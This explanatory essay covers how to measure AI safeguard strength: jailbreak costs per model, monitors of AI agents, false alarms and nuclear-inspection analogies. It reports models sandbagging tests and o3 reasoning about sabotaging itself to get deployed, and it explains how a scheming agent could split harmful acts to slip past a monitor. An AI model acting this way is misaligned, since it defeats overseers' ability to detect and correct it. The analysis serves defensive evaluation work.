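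No measured success rate, however low, can establish the worst case. The cryptographer's curve shows how likely the best possible attack is to succeed at each budget, whereas a tester measures one attacker's results. If the judge is accurate, the best attack must do at least as well as the tested one, allowing for chance, and may do far better. A high rate can therefore refute a developer's claim that attacks succeed at most 1% of the time, as long as the attacker fits the threat model. A low rate supports the claim only to the extent that the tester's attacker was about as good as the ones the developer is worried about. Argon's rate rose from 0% to 34% with a better attacker and more tries.

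## How much an attack costs

*Attacker cost* is what an attacker must put in to reach a stated level of success, such as a jailbreak that works on three quarters of the forbidden requests in a domain. It consists of time, money, skill, access (such as an account or a copy of the model's parameters) and knowledge of how the defense works. People who judge a defense by attacker cost call it broken when the attackers it was meant to stop can put in enough to beat it.

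Attackers can often substitute one resource for another. An attacker with no skill can sometimes buy a ready-made jailbreak, and one who has a copy of the filter can test attacks on it privately instead of opening new accounts. A tester who reports only hours or only dollars therefore leaves out much of what the attack required.

### Minutes for safes, points for firewalls

The American testing company UL rates safes by how long they resist its staff. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of work with hand tools, drills and other portable electric tools. For TL-30, the testers get 30 minutes and can also use power saws, and for TRTL-30 they can add a cutting torch. Only the time a tool is working on the safe counts, and the testers can study the construction drawings first. Burglars can open a TL-30 safe, but the rating implies that they would need half an hour of noisy work,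 which is enough protection if a guard comes past every 20 minutes.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls, cover more than time. Evaluators look for attacks that would work on the product and give each one points for what it demands of the attacker. These are some of the scores:

| What the attack demands | Lowest score | A middling score | Highest score |
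|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Skill | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 | Several custom-built kinds: 9 |

The total is the *attack potential* an attacker needs. If any workable attack scores below 10, the product gets no rating. If every workable attack scores at least 25, the product counts as resistant to attackers with high potential.

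Chatbots would do badly on this scale. The attack that took AISI's testers seven hours would score zero for time, six for expertise, and little or nothing for the rest, since anybody can open an account and use a laptop. The attacks that fully defeated Anthropic's original classifiers, at an average of 27 hours, would score about one point more. A public jailbreak that works in ten minutes would score between zero and three. All of these systems would go unrated, so the scale is too coarse to measure the progress developers have made, but it gives some idea of how little even the harder attacks on AI safeguards require by the standards of older security products.

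### What an attacker can or will pay

The decision rule behind these ratings is that a defense holds against a particular attacker if beating it costs more than that attacker can pay, or more than they are willing to pay. If C is the cost of the attack, B the attacker's budget and V what success is worth to them, the defense holds when

C > min(B, V)

A defense can count as unbroken even though a bypass exists, if the bypass takes more effort than the result is worth. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is meant to keep the endings of novels secret. A customer can learn an ending by buying the novel for $10, so getting it from the chatbot is worth $10 at most. If that takes an afternoon of trial and error, most customers won't bother.

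Suppose a jailbreak for a more dangerous model costs $1,000 to find. Most hobbyists would not pay that to see a chatbot misbehave, but the cost may not deter those who enjoy spending hours on the search. They also tend to publish what they find.

A criminal group cares about profit. If the jailbroken model adds $50 of profit per victim, the group recovers a $1,000 attack cost after 20 victims and a $14,000 cost after 280. Reaching 280 victims may still be easy for a group that sends out millions of fraudulent messages. It therefore matters a great deal whether the developer notices and closes the jailbreak before the group recovers its costs.

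Either sum is trivial to a state, and no price a developer could plausibly impose would exceed its budget. The defense might still hold in a sense, because a state that employs its own weapons chemists may gain very little from a chatbot's advice, which would make V small even though B is enormous.

The untrained person who wants to build a weapon is in the opposite position. They might gladly spend everything they have, but they have little money and even less skill, so B protects the public. Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop this kind of attacker, and a fairly modest cost could be enough.

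The rule is hard to apply because hardly anyone knows B or V, and developers seldom publish a figure for C that they would defend. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Testers have made more progress in measuring C than in deciding how high it needs to be.

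### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI measures C in hours of expert work. In two of its tests on biological misuse, testers achieved universal jailbreaks that worked about equally well, taking 10 minutes on an earlier model and over seven hours on a later one. They used an attack that was already public on the earlier model but had to invent their own for the later one.

Reusing a public attack therefore took 10 minutes, while discovering a new one took seven hours. The 10 minutes doesn't include the time somebody had already spent discovering the public attack, perhaps days. The later model was clearly better, since well-known attacks no longer worked on it. It's less clear that it was 40 times better, as people usually take the comparison to mean.

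With only one timing per model, luck also affects the measured gap. Suppose testers find working attacks at random, at a constant average rate. If the two models were equally hard to beat, the later one would still take at least 42 times as long in about 2% of such comparisons, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But if attacks are found at random in this way, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600.

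The timings also depend on what the attacker asks for. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the Institute's researchers (Davies, 2025), describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. The developer had put most of its effort into biology. Davies thinks this helps explain why a model can look robust in its developer's documents and ridiculous on social media the same day. Timings also varied between developers, with some of the latest models at the time taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

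When AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Targeted work by the developer seems to matter much more, which is partly good news because developers can choose to do it.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says that the team is working on better ones. One difficulty is that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenses improve, so an expert can probably achieve more in an hour in 2026 than in 2025. Breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours in 2026, close to the seven hours that an attack took the year before, but safeguards may still have improved in between.

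### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI measures C in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's July ranking, describes how the team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500.

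The team tried every attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, the team tried it on 24 new ones. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

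| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the dollar figure is the amount the team spent on a model's answers divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. An attacker wouldn't pay quite that amount, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Many of the 63 could also be small variations on one idea, which would make it harder to find any of them than if all 63 were unrelated.

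Timm and colleagues therefore made another estimate, for an attacker who tests one candidate at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100 to make sure it's reliable. The expected cost is roughly

price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried

with an upward correction if the successful candidates resemble one another. By this method a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the quick screening and gave every candidate the full test would pay between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. So FAR.AI's headline that both models broke for under $300 is true of the average but not, in Gemini's case, of the more careful estimate.

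The order of the models stays the same however the team calculates the cost, but the order of the domains changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* singles out cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the more careful estimate it's the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. A buyer can therefore rely on the comparison between models, but not much on the price for a particular domain.

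Random search broke neither model in the fifth domain, biology. The announcement nevertheless describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested", which goes beyond what the technical report supports. The automated judge may have missed some biological jailbreaks. People who checked a sample of its verdicts found that it had missed a third of the successful biological answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% it needed to pass. But the judge also missed 27% of the successes in explosives, where plenty of jailbreaks passed, so the judge must be much better at recognizing some kinds of answer than others.

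### What it means that two models held

FAR.AI's announcement says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held". The $14,000 figure that accompanies this claim is an estimate based on a statistical rule for searches that find nothing, not the price of a known attack. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the candidates do. An attacker who draws from the same pool should then expect to try more than 300 candidates before finding one that works, and the team calculated what that would cost.

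This makes the figure mostly a measure of how far the team searched. If the team had tried ten times as many candidates without success, it would have reported a much higher minimum for the same models. The minimum is $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which the search failed, including Grok and Gemini in biology. The minimum also applies only to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could succeed with the first candidate.

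More important, the figure applies only to this method of attack. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's answers, including one that Davies and others had published in 2026. They present their test as a minimal standard, so passing it doesn't prove that a model is secure.

Neither the random search nor the expert's 500 attacks produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's testers got past its safeguards in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, that would be $3,000 of labor. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, but the results are compatible even if it didn't, because AISI's experts could invent new attacks while FAR.AI's tests were limited to its toolkit.

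*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the dollar figures also leave out labor and the cost of building the toolkit. It describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $58 to break Grok, but most of the building blocks were public, and even a figure 20 times higher would be under $1,200.

An attacker who doesn't care which model they use will choose the one that costs least to break. Breaking Claude costs $14,000 and breaking Grok costs $58, so they would use Grok. Claude's safeguards then hold under the decision rule, because nobody would pay the higher price, but the public is no safer. This is less of a problem if the best-defended models are also much more capable, because then the cheaper model isn't really a substitute.

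### Paying once and using it many times

A common objection to measuring attacks by their cost is that an attacker has to discover a jailbreak only once. If discovery costs D and each use afterwards costs u, then the average cost over n uses is

D / n + u

Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to discover and one minute to apply. If it is used only once, the attack takes 421 minutes in total. Over 1,000 uses, the average falls to about 1.4 minutes per use, whether one person or 1,000 people use it.

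Evaluators of smart cards, the chips in bank cards and passports, give each attack points for the effort of working it out and demonstrating it, and separate points for the effort of repeating it from instructions. AI testers rarely score these separately, although their results often include both kinds of effort.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that FAR.AI's team made directly. A jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model then worked on 100% of the requests without any changes, and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took longer, about 45 and 150 minutes, but worked slightly less often, 99.6% of the time.

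Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% with a jailbreak. The attack used the same short text every time, so once an attacker has it, the cost of each further request is close to zero.

The best reply to the objection is that developers of hosted models can force attackers to find new jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Sharing a jailbreak widely lowers the average cost per attacker, but it also makes the developer more likely to learn about the jailbreak and fix it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly for this reason, so they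 expressed the underlying ideas in new words.

That reply has limits. The ideas behind a jailbreak evidently still work after its exact wording stops working, since the rebuilt versions did very well against Grok and Gemini. A developer can also fix only what it knows about, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find. The reply fails altogether for an open-weight model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where n can grow for as long as anyone uses the model. Its developer could have blocked the old jailbreak when it released the new model, but evidently didn't.

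For hosted models, an estimate of the time or money needed to find a jailbreak is more useful alongside an estimate of how long the jailbreak will keep working. Spending seven hours to find one is a serious nuisance to a criminal group if the developer blocks it within a day, but hardly matters if it works for six months.

### Experts' hours and novices' hours

Another objection is that these tests measure how long professionals take to break a model. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Nobody knows how much longer, and some novices would never succeed.

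FAR.AI's two searches, one by an expert and one random, give a rough idea of how much skill reduces the work of an attack. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The random search therefore needed about 12 times as many candidates per universal jailbreak on Grok and about 26 times as many on Gemini. The real difference may be larger, because the expert had to spread the 500 attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies instead of concentrating on the best, or smaller, because a real novice would probably do a little better than a program that chooses at random. Against Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, this kind of skill made no visible difference, since neither search found anything.

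For a developer that is mainly worried about novices, an expert's time is a cautious estimate when the novices work alone. If experts need seven hours to discover a jailbreak, novices working alone will nearly always need more. But novices can also use skills that would be hard to acquire themselves, once somebody has turned those skills into text or software that is easy to copy. The 15-minute attack on DeepSeek took almost no skill, because somebody more skilled had already posted it. A toolkit like FAR.AI's does something similar on a larger scale, since anyone who had it could try thousands of combinations without understanding any of them.

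It would help if testers timed novices as well as experts, with and without access to attacks circulating online. How long an expert takes to break a defense isn't enough to show whether it stops the people it was built to stop.

### When AI does the attacking

AI agents can now search for attacks, which replaces expensive human hours with computing. In early 2025 they were not very good at it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the papers and code for defenses of image classifiers and asked them to write programs that would defeat those defenses. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75% of 24 defenses from a self-study course, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research projects. The best agent on the research implementations beat 21%.

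The course's defenses were also versions of published ones, but rewritten to be as simple and clear as possible. So at least some of the real defenses' protection in 2025 came from messy code, which a human expert could get through with patience but the agents of the time mostly couldn't. Even when Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the paper that explained how to beat a defense, the agent did not do significantly better.

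Agents have improved a lot since then. In 2026, AI coding assistants designed tailored attacks on defenses against prompt injection, and Kurakin and colleagues' team of agents beat a model that weaker attackers had never beaten. Neither result measures what an attack costs, and the researchers had money and expertise that most attackers lack. But in both cases the agents did work that would once have taken a skilled person many hours.

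Cost figures go out of date quickly, even if the model under attack never changes. If cheaper computing and better agents halved the cost of an attack every six months, a jailbreak that costs $14,000 today would cost less than $1,000 in two years. Nobody has measured the real rate, which could be faster or slower.

Developers benefit from the same tools. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks found by its own attacking model, and a developer that can search for jailbreaks cheaply can block many of them before release. Developers of hosted models may gain an advantage over attackers, because they can see inside their own systems and attackers usually can't. Developers of open-weight models seem unlikely to gain one, since attackers can keep searching for jailbreaks after the developer has released the model and stopped work on its defenses.

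A defense that is too expensive for attackers to break for 18 months can be useful even if anyone can break it afterward. AISI points out that building a model with any given capability keeps getting cheaper, so dangerous capabilities will probably become available without safeguards sooner or later. Strong defenses on the best models can delay that point and create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare.

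Automated attackers save labor by sending more queries, which the developer of a hosted model can see. A patient human expert may not have this weakness. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts to compile its ranking. If a developer closed an attacker's account after the first hundred suspicious prompts, the attacker would have to keep finding new accounts, and the $58 figure for Grok doesn't include that cost.

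## When the test is whether harmful acts are caught

Researchers in AI control assume that the AI system may itself be the adversary, and ask whether people would catch it before it did serious harm. They base this standard on a difference between models and users. A banned user can often open another account, but a developer that catches a model in sabotage can withdraw all its copies, which run on the same parameters.

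The assumption is useful even to people who doubt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, lists three conditions for AI systems to escape human control: they are able to undermine it, they tend to use that ability, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is. Control researchers assume the first two conditions hold and work on the third. The field is still young, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among the topics that need more research.

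The number that matters under this standard is the *detection probability*, the chance that somebody notices a harmful act in time to respond.

### One act or thirty

Suppose the owner of the imaginary bookshop lets an AI agent pay the suppliers, and the agent is secretly out to send $3,000 to a stranger. The bank caps each transfer at $100, so the theft takes 30 transfers. If a monitor catches each one with probability q, and its chances on different transfers are independent, the probability that n transfers all go unseen is

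(1 − q)^n

If q is 0.1, the monitor misses all 30 transfers about 4% of the time. Without the bank's cap, the agent could send the $3,000 at once, and the same monitor would miss it 90% of the time.

| Harmful acts needed | All unseen if the monitor catches 1% of acts | If it catches 10% | If it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% | One in a billion |
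| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | Practically never |

This is why one undetected act doesn't necessarily mean the defense is broken. The first stolen $100 would show that the monitor is broken under the any-bypass standard, but under this one the owner may have accepted that loss in advance, as long as the agent probably won't get to $3,000.

But a single detected act can be decisive, because the owner can cut the agent off and the company that made the model can retrain or withdraw it everywhere. These responses depend on someone believing the alarm. If the owner dismisses half of all true alarms as glitches, the monitor in effect catches only 5% of the transfers, and the chance of the full theft rises from 4% to 21%. Retraining can also backfire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that penalizing a model for evading oversight can train it to produce outputs that evade the monitor rather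 than to do what people intended. If a developer retrained the agent after each catch, the agent might keep stealing without setting off the alarm.

The calculation slightly overstates how well the monitor prevents harm, because it counts a catch on the last act. If nobody can undo the harm, that alarm comes too late. This makes little difference for the 30 transfers, since the monitor has 29 earlier chances and the probability of failure rises only from 4.2% to 4.7%. When a single act does the harm, the monitor has no earlier chance. An alarm after the bank has sent the $3,000 is useful only if the owner can get the money back, so the monitor has to stop the transfer and not just report it.

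The bank's cap protected the owner more than most improvements to the monitor could. Without it, the monitor would have to catch 96% of large transfers, instead of 10% of small ones, to do equally well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an AI system's permissions and its access to outside resources among the main factors in a deployment's risk. Restricting them can turn harm that takes one act into harm that takes many. However, an adversary with both a 30-step plan and a one-step plan would presumably choose the one-step plan, so the 4% chance of evading the monitor offers little reassurance until someone has looked for shorter plans.

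### When the acts aren't independent

The 4% also depends on the monitor getting a fresh chance with each transfer. Imagine instead that there's a 50% chance that the monitor has a blind spot for the agent's method and never notices it, and that otherwise it catches 20% of the transfers. The average is still 10%, but now all 30 go unseen about half the time, and they would still go unseen about half the time if there were 1,000 of them. Whenever some methods are harder to notice than others and the agent sticks to one, the simple formula understates the danger. (The same kind of unevenness makes the retry formula overstate what an outside attacker can achieve.)

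An adversary may also be able to make each act smaller. When q is low, the chance that everything goes unseen is close to e^(−nq), so it depends on nq, the expected number of catches if the agent carries on to the end. Suppose the agent sends 60 transfers of $50. If the monitor catches half as large a share of these as it would of the larger transfers, the agent gains almost nothing. If it catches only 2% of them, the chance of the full theft rises to 30%.

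Dependence can also help the defender. An accountant who compares the month's payments with the suppliers' invoices might notice that $3,000 is missing, even if every transfer looked normal by itself. This check differs from the monitor's, and making the transfers smaller doesn't defeat it.

### A thousand false alarms

So far the monitor has had only thefts to look at. Real monitors mostly see harmless acts, and this creates a problem that researchers on computer break-ins worked out a quarter of a century ago. Let b be the share of acts that are harmful (the *base rate*), s the share of harmful acts that set off an alarm, and f the share of harmless acts that do. The share of alarms that are real is then

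b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

A monitor might catch 99% of harmful acts and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. If one act in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, even though most people would call it 99% accurate. Overlooking how rare harmful acts are is an example of the *base-rate fallacy*.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and one security officer who also had other duties. Even if the detector never missed an intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only 2% of alarms were real. For two thirds to be real, the rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. The detection rate mattered much less. At that lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real even if the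 detector caught only 70% of intrusions. In the published tests Axelsson compared with these requirements, several detectors had false alarm rates between 10 and 1,000 times too high, though the best ones came close.

The absence of an alarm isn't very informative either. On Axelsson's network, someone without a detector who assumed that every event was harmless would be right 99.998% of the time.

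False alarms do damage through their effect on the people who have to answer them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. Axelsson also cites a 1948 source for the idea that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

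Even investigators who keep trusting the alarms can check only a limited number of them. Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 acts a day, one of them harmful, and its staff can investigate 50 alarms a day. The monitor described above produces about 1,000 alarms a day. If they all look equally serious, the staff will reach only 5% of them, and the chance of catching a given harmful act falls from 99% to about 5%. At one harmful act a day, there is about a 22% chance that the staff will catch none in 30 days.

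The company could catch more harmful acts by raising the monitor's alarm threshold, even though the monitor would then flag fewer of them. Suppose it flagged only 60% of harmful acts but also only one harmless act in 10,000. The staff would get about 10 alarms a day, investigate them all, and catch 60% of harmful acts, about 12 times as many as before. A developer that reports only its monitor's detection rate therefore leaves out the false alarm rate and the number of investigators, either of which may matter more.

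The staff can also reduce the load by starting with the most suspicious alarms, or by sorting them with a second check that uses more compute, as Anthropic does with its filters. A second check that wrongly passed on only 1% of the false alarms would leave about 10 false alarms a day. In practice it would probably leave more, because an unusual but harmless act that triggers one check is likely to trigger another. The company could also do without investigators and have the monitor block whatever it flags, but at the original threshold this would stop 1,000 legitimate acts a day.

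The base rate is the least certain of these numbers. Axelsson admitted that the network figures were assumptions, and nobody knows the right figures for AI agents. If one act in 1,000 were harmful, about 9% of the first monitor's alarms would be real, a rate investigators might well tolerate. But a model that behaves perfectly for a year and then does one terrible thing would have a base rate far below one in 100,000.

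### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

Nuclear inspectors have had to quantify these questions for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. To plan its inspections, it analyzes the routes by which a state could get enough material for a weapon. According to the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, this analysis involves no "judgements about a State's intention to pursue any such path". Control researchers take much the same approach to AI models, analyzing what a model could do without judging whether it intends to do it.

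The IAEA specifies how much, how surely and how soon. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, for example 8 kilograms of plutonium. When inspectors check a store of material, they choose a sample large enough to give a stated detection probability, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. And they aim to notice a diversion within a certain time, which depends on how long the material would take to turn into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives these figures:

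| Material | Time to turn it into weapon parts | Target for noticing a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as unused compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The glossary distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity in one go, from *protracted diversion*, in which it takes a little at a time. This is the difference between one transfer of $3,000 and 30 of $100, and it affects how many items inspectors have to check. If a store holds N containers, a state would have to empty at least D of them to get a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, then the inspectors check

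N × (1 − β^(1/D))

containers, rounded up. For 100 containers with 1 kilogram of plutonium each, a state would have to empty eight, and inspectors who want a 90% detection probability check 26. If each container held 8 kilograms, emptying one would be enough, and the inspectors would have to check 90. A state could also take a little from every container, in which case the inspectors would certainly pick one with something missing but might not be able to measure the loss. The IAEA therefore multiplies the chance of choosing a tampered container by the chance of recognizing it. Testers of an AI monitor could use the same distinction, since a monitor may fail because it never looked at an act or because it looked and saw nothing wrong.

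An acceptable false alarm rate depends on how many tests are run. The IAEA generally keeps the false alarm probability of its statistical tests at around 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. At that rate, a hundred inspections with one test each would produce about one false alarm. The same rate would have been unworkable on Axelsson's network, where every 100,000 events would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

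In the early 1990s, the discovery of secret nuclear activities in Iraq and some other countries showed that the IAEA had concentrated too much on the facilities that governments had declared. A 90% chance of detection at a declared plant doesn't help if the bomb program is somewhere else. Similarly, a developer's monitor may be very good at catching harmful acts among those it covers, but miss one that a model carries out through a tool nobody connected to the monitor.

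AI developers haven't agreed on anything like a significant quantity. It is hard to say how much sabotaged code or how many copied files would amount to a catastrophe, and the answer must differ between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's risk report, for example, relied on the word "likely". The IAEA's numbers are open to criticism, but critics can at least see that a 20% detection probability is low and argue about whether it's enough.

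### Protection has to outlast detection and response

The first two rows of the table above contain a problem. A state that started with plutonium metal could have the parts of a weapon ready in 10 days, about three weeks before the deadline for noticing that the metal was gone. The security writer Winn Schwartau turned this concern into a rule, known as *time-based security*. A defense works if

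P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long detection takes and R is how long it takes to respond. In Schwartau's example, robbers smash the window of a jewelry store. The glass gives no protection worth counting, the alarm goes off after about a second, and the robbers expect the police in two minutes. They therefore have 121 seconds in the store, however good the alarm is. The TL-30 safe with a guard every 20 minutes passes the test, as long as the guard needs less than 10 minutes to stop the burglars.

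Detecting a harmful act quickly does little good if nobody can respond. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines jet locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew to Geneva. The authorities knew about the hijacking well before the plane landed, but no Swiss fighter took off because the Swiss air force operated only during office hours. Italian and French jets escorted the plane instead. The hijacker was an insider who was supposed to be at the controls, and AI control researchers have a similar position in mind for an AI system.

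For an AI agent, P is the time between its first harmful act and the point at which nobody can undo the damage. P may be very short because software acts quickly. Suppose the bookshop's agent makes its 30 transfers an hour apart, and somebody takes 24 hours to review an alarm and cut the agent off. Only an alarm on one of the first five transfers would stop the agent before it sent the last one, so the chance of the full theft is 59% rather than 4%. If the agent made one transfer a day, the chance would be only about 5% with the same monitor and response time.

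The owner can fix this by reducing D or R, or by increasing P. Faster review reduces D. Software that freezes the account at the first alarm reduces R to almost nothing, but it also freezes the account for false alarms. It may be easier to increase P. If the bank holds every transfer for two days, the owner has time to cancel the fraudulent ones. Developers can similarly delay an agent's most dangerous actions, or require a person to approve them, while leaving harmless ones alone.

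### What breaks a claim about detection

The most direct way to break such a claim is to show that the detection probability is lower than the safety case needs. The required probability depends on the harm. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful acts is far better than the owner needs against 30 small transfers. The same monitor is broken in a safety case that requires a 95% chance of stopping one catastrophic act.

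The lower requirement is also much easier to gather evidence for. Testers usually estimate the detection probability by staging harmful acts and counting how many the monitor catches. If they stage three small thefts and the monitor catches two, that is good evidence that it catches at least 10%, since a monitor with a lower catch rate would have less than a 3% chance of doing that well. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, they would need 29 catches in a row, and to show that it catches at least 99%, they would need 299. A safety case for harm that takes a single act therefore needs a better monitor and many more tests.

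A slow response can break the claim even if the monitor is perfect. This failure doesn't show up in a test that only counts alarms. Testers would have to stage a harmful act without warning the staff, perhaps on a Sunday night, and time how long the staff took to stop it.

The hardest case is when the AI system behaves differently during tests, because then nobody can trust the resulting figure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognize that a prompt is part of a test. During one evaluation, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the question of whether to "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed". In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

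Testers often have a model play the attacker to see whether the monitor can catch it. If the model holds back, the monitor will look better than it is. Suppose the model recognizes four out of five tests and attacks so clumsily in those that the monitor catches it 99% of the time. A measured detection rate of 90% could then mean a rate of only 54% when the model doesn't hold back. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by having skilled people plan the attacks, but people may not think of the attacks that a capable model would.

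After a finding of this kind, the monitor might still catch 90% of harmful acts, but the evidence no longer supports that claim. This is enough to break a safety case, because a safety case includes the argument for its conclusion. The IAEA applies a similar rule to states. If inspectors find signs of tampering with their equipment, or a government keeps them out of a place they have a right to see, they treat it as a possible anomaly even if no material is known to be missing. Similarly, a developer whose model behaves differently under test should investigate that as a warning, even if the monitor hasn't caught a harmful act.

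## What failed attacks and repairs prove

It is harder to show that a defense isn't broken than to show that it is. One successful attack is enough to show that a defense can fail, but however many attacks testers try without success, another might still work.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, concluded from this asymmetry that observation can confirm claims of insecurity but never refute them. Suppose a consultant tells the bookshop's owner that without a filter, the chatbot will leak an ending. A leak would prove the consultant right, but after a year without one, the consultant could still say that it just hasn't happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, and even that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

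The same problem affects any claim that a measure is *necessary* for security, because it implies that every system without the measure is insecure. Refuting it would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. A single successful attack can refute a claim that a measure is *sufficient*.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The filter is enough to keep endings secret | One leaked ending |
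| Without the filter, an ending will leak | Nothing, since the leak may still be to come |
| Without the filter, an ending will leak within 30 days | 30 days without a leak |

People easily mistake "sufficient" for "necessary" because the same evidence seems to support both. Every shop that has a filter and keeps its secrets makes filters look both effective and essential, but looking only at shops with filters could disprove only the claim that filters are effective.

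Herley's main worry is that security measures accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation justifies dropping one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with moderately strong passwords, this would mean memorizing 4,525 random bits, about as hard as learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. AI developers could end up in a similar position if they added a filter after every published jailbreak and never removed one after a year without new jailbreaks.

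### Objections to Herley

Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called the argument "both true and not true". He wrote that people can still estimate what different measures cost and achieve, even if this is "more of an art than a science". Herley agreed in the comments and wanted to see many more such estimates. People also do sometimes drop security measures. In 2017, for example, NIST advised organizations to stop requiring regular password changes.

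One of Schneier's readers objected that security is a matter of degree. Herley had anticipated this in the paper. If shops with a filter leak no less often than shops without one, a supporter of filters can still explain the result away. The filter may be a backup, like a lifeboat, that matters only in an emergency. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or leaks may be so rare that detecting a difference would take millions of observations. All three explanations are sometimes correct, so Herley asks people who recommend a measure to state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" isn't an acceptable condition, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough.

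Another reader pointed out that some programming languages provably rule out certain bugs. Herley accepted that people can prove such properties but replied that no one can test whether a system needs them. Likewise, CaMeL's guarantee is testable, but no experiment could show that every safe assistant must have one like it.

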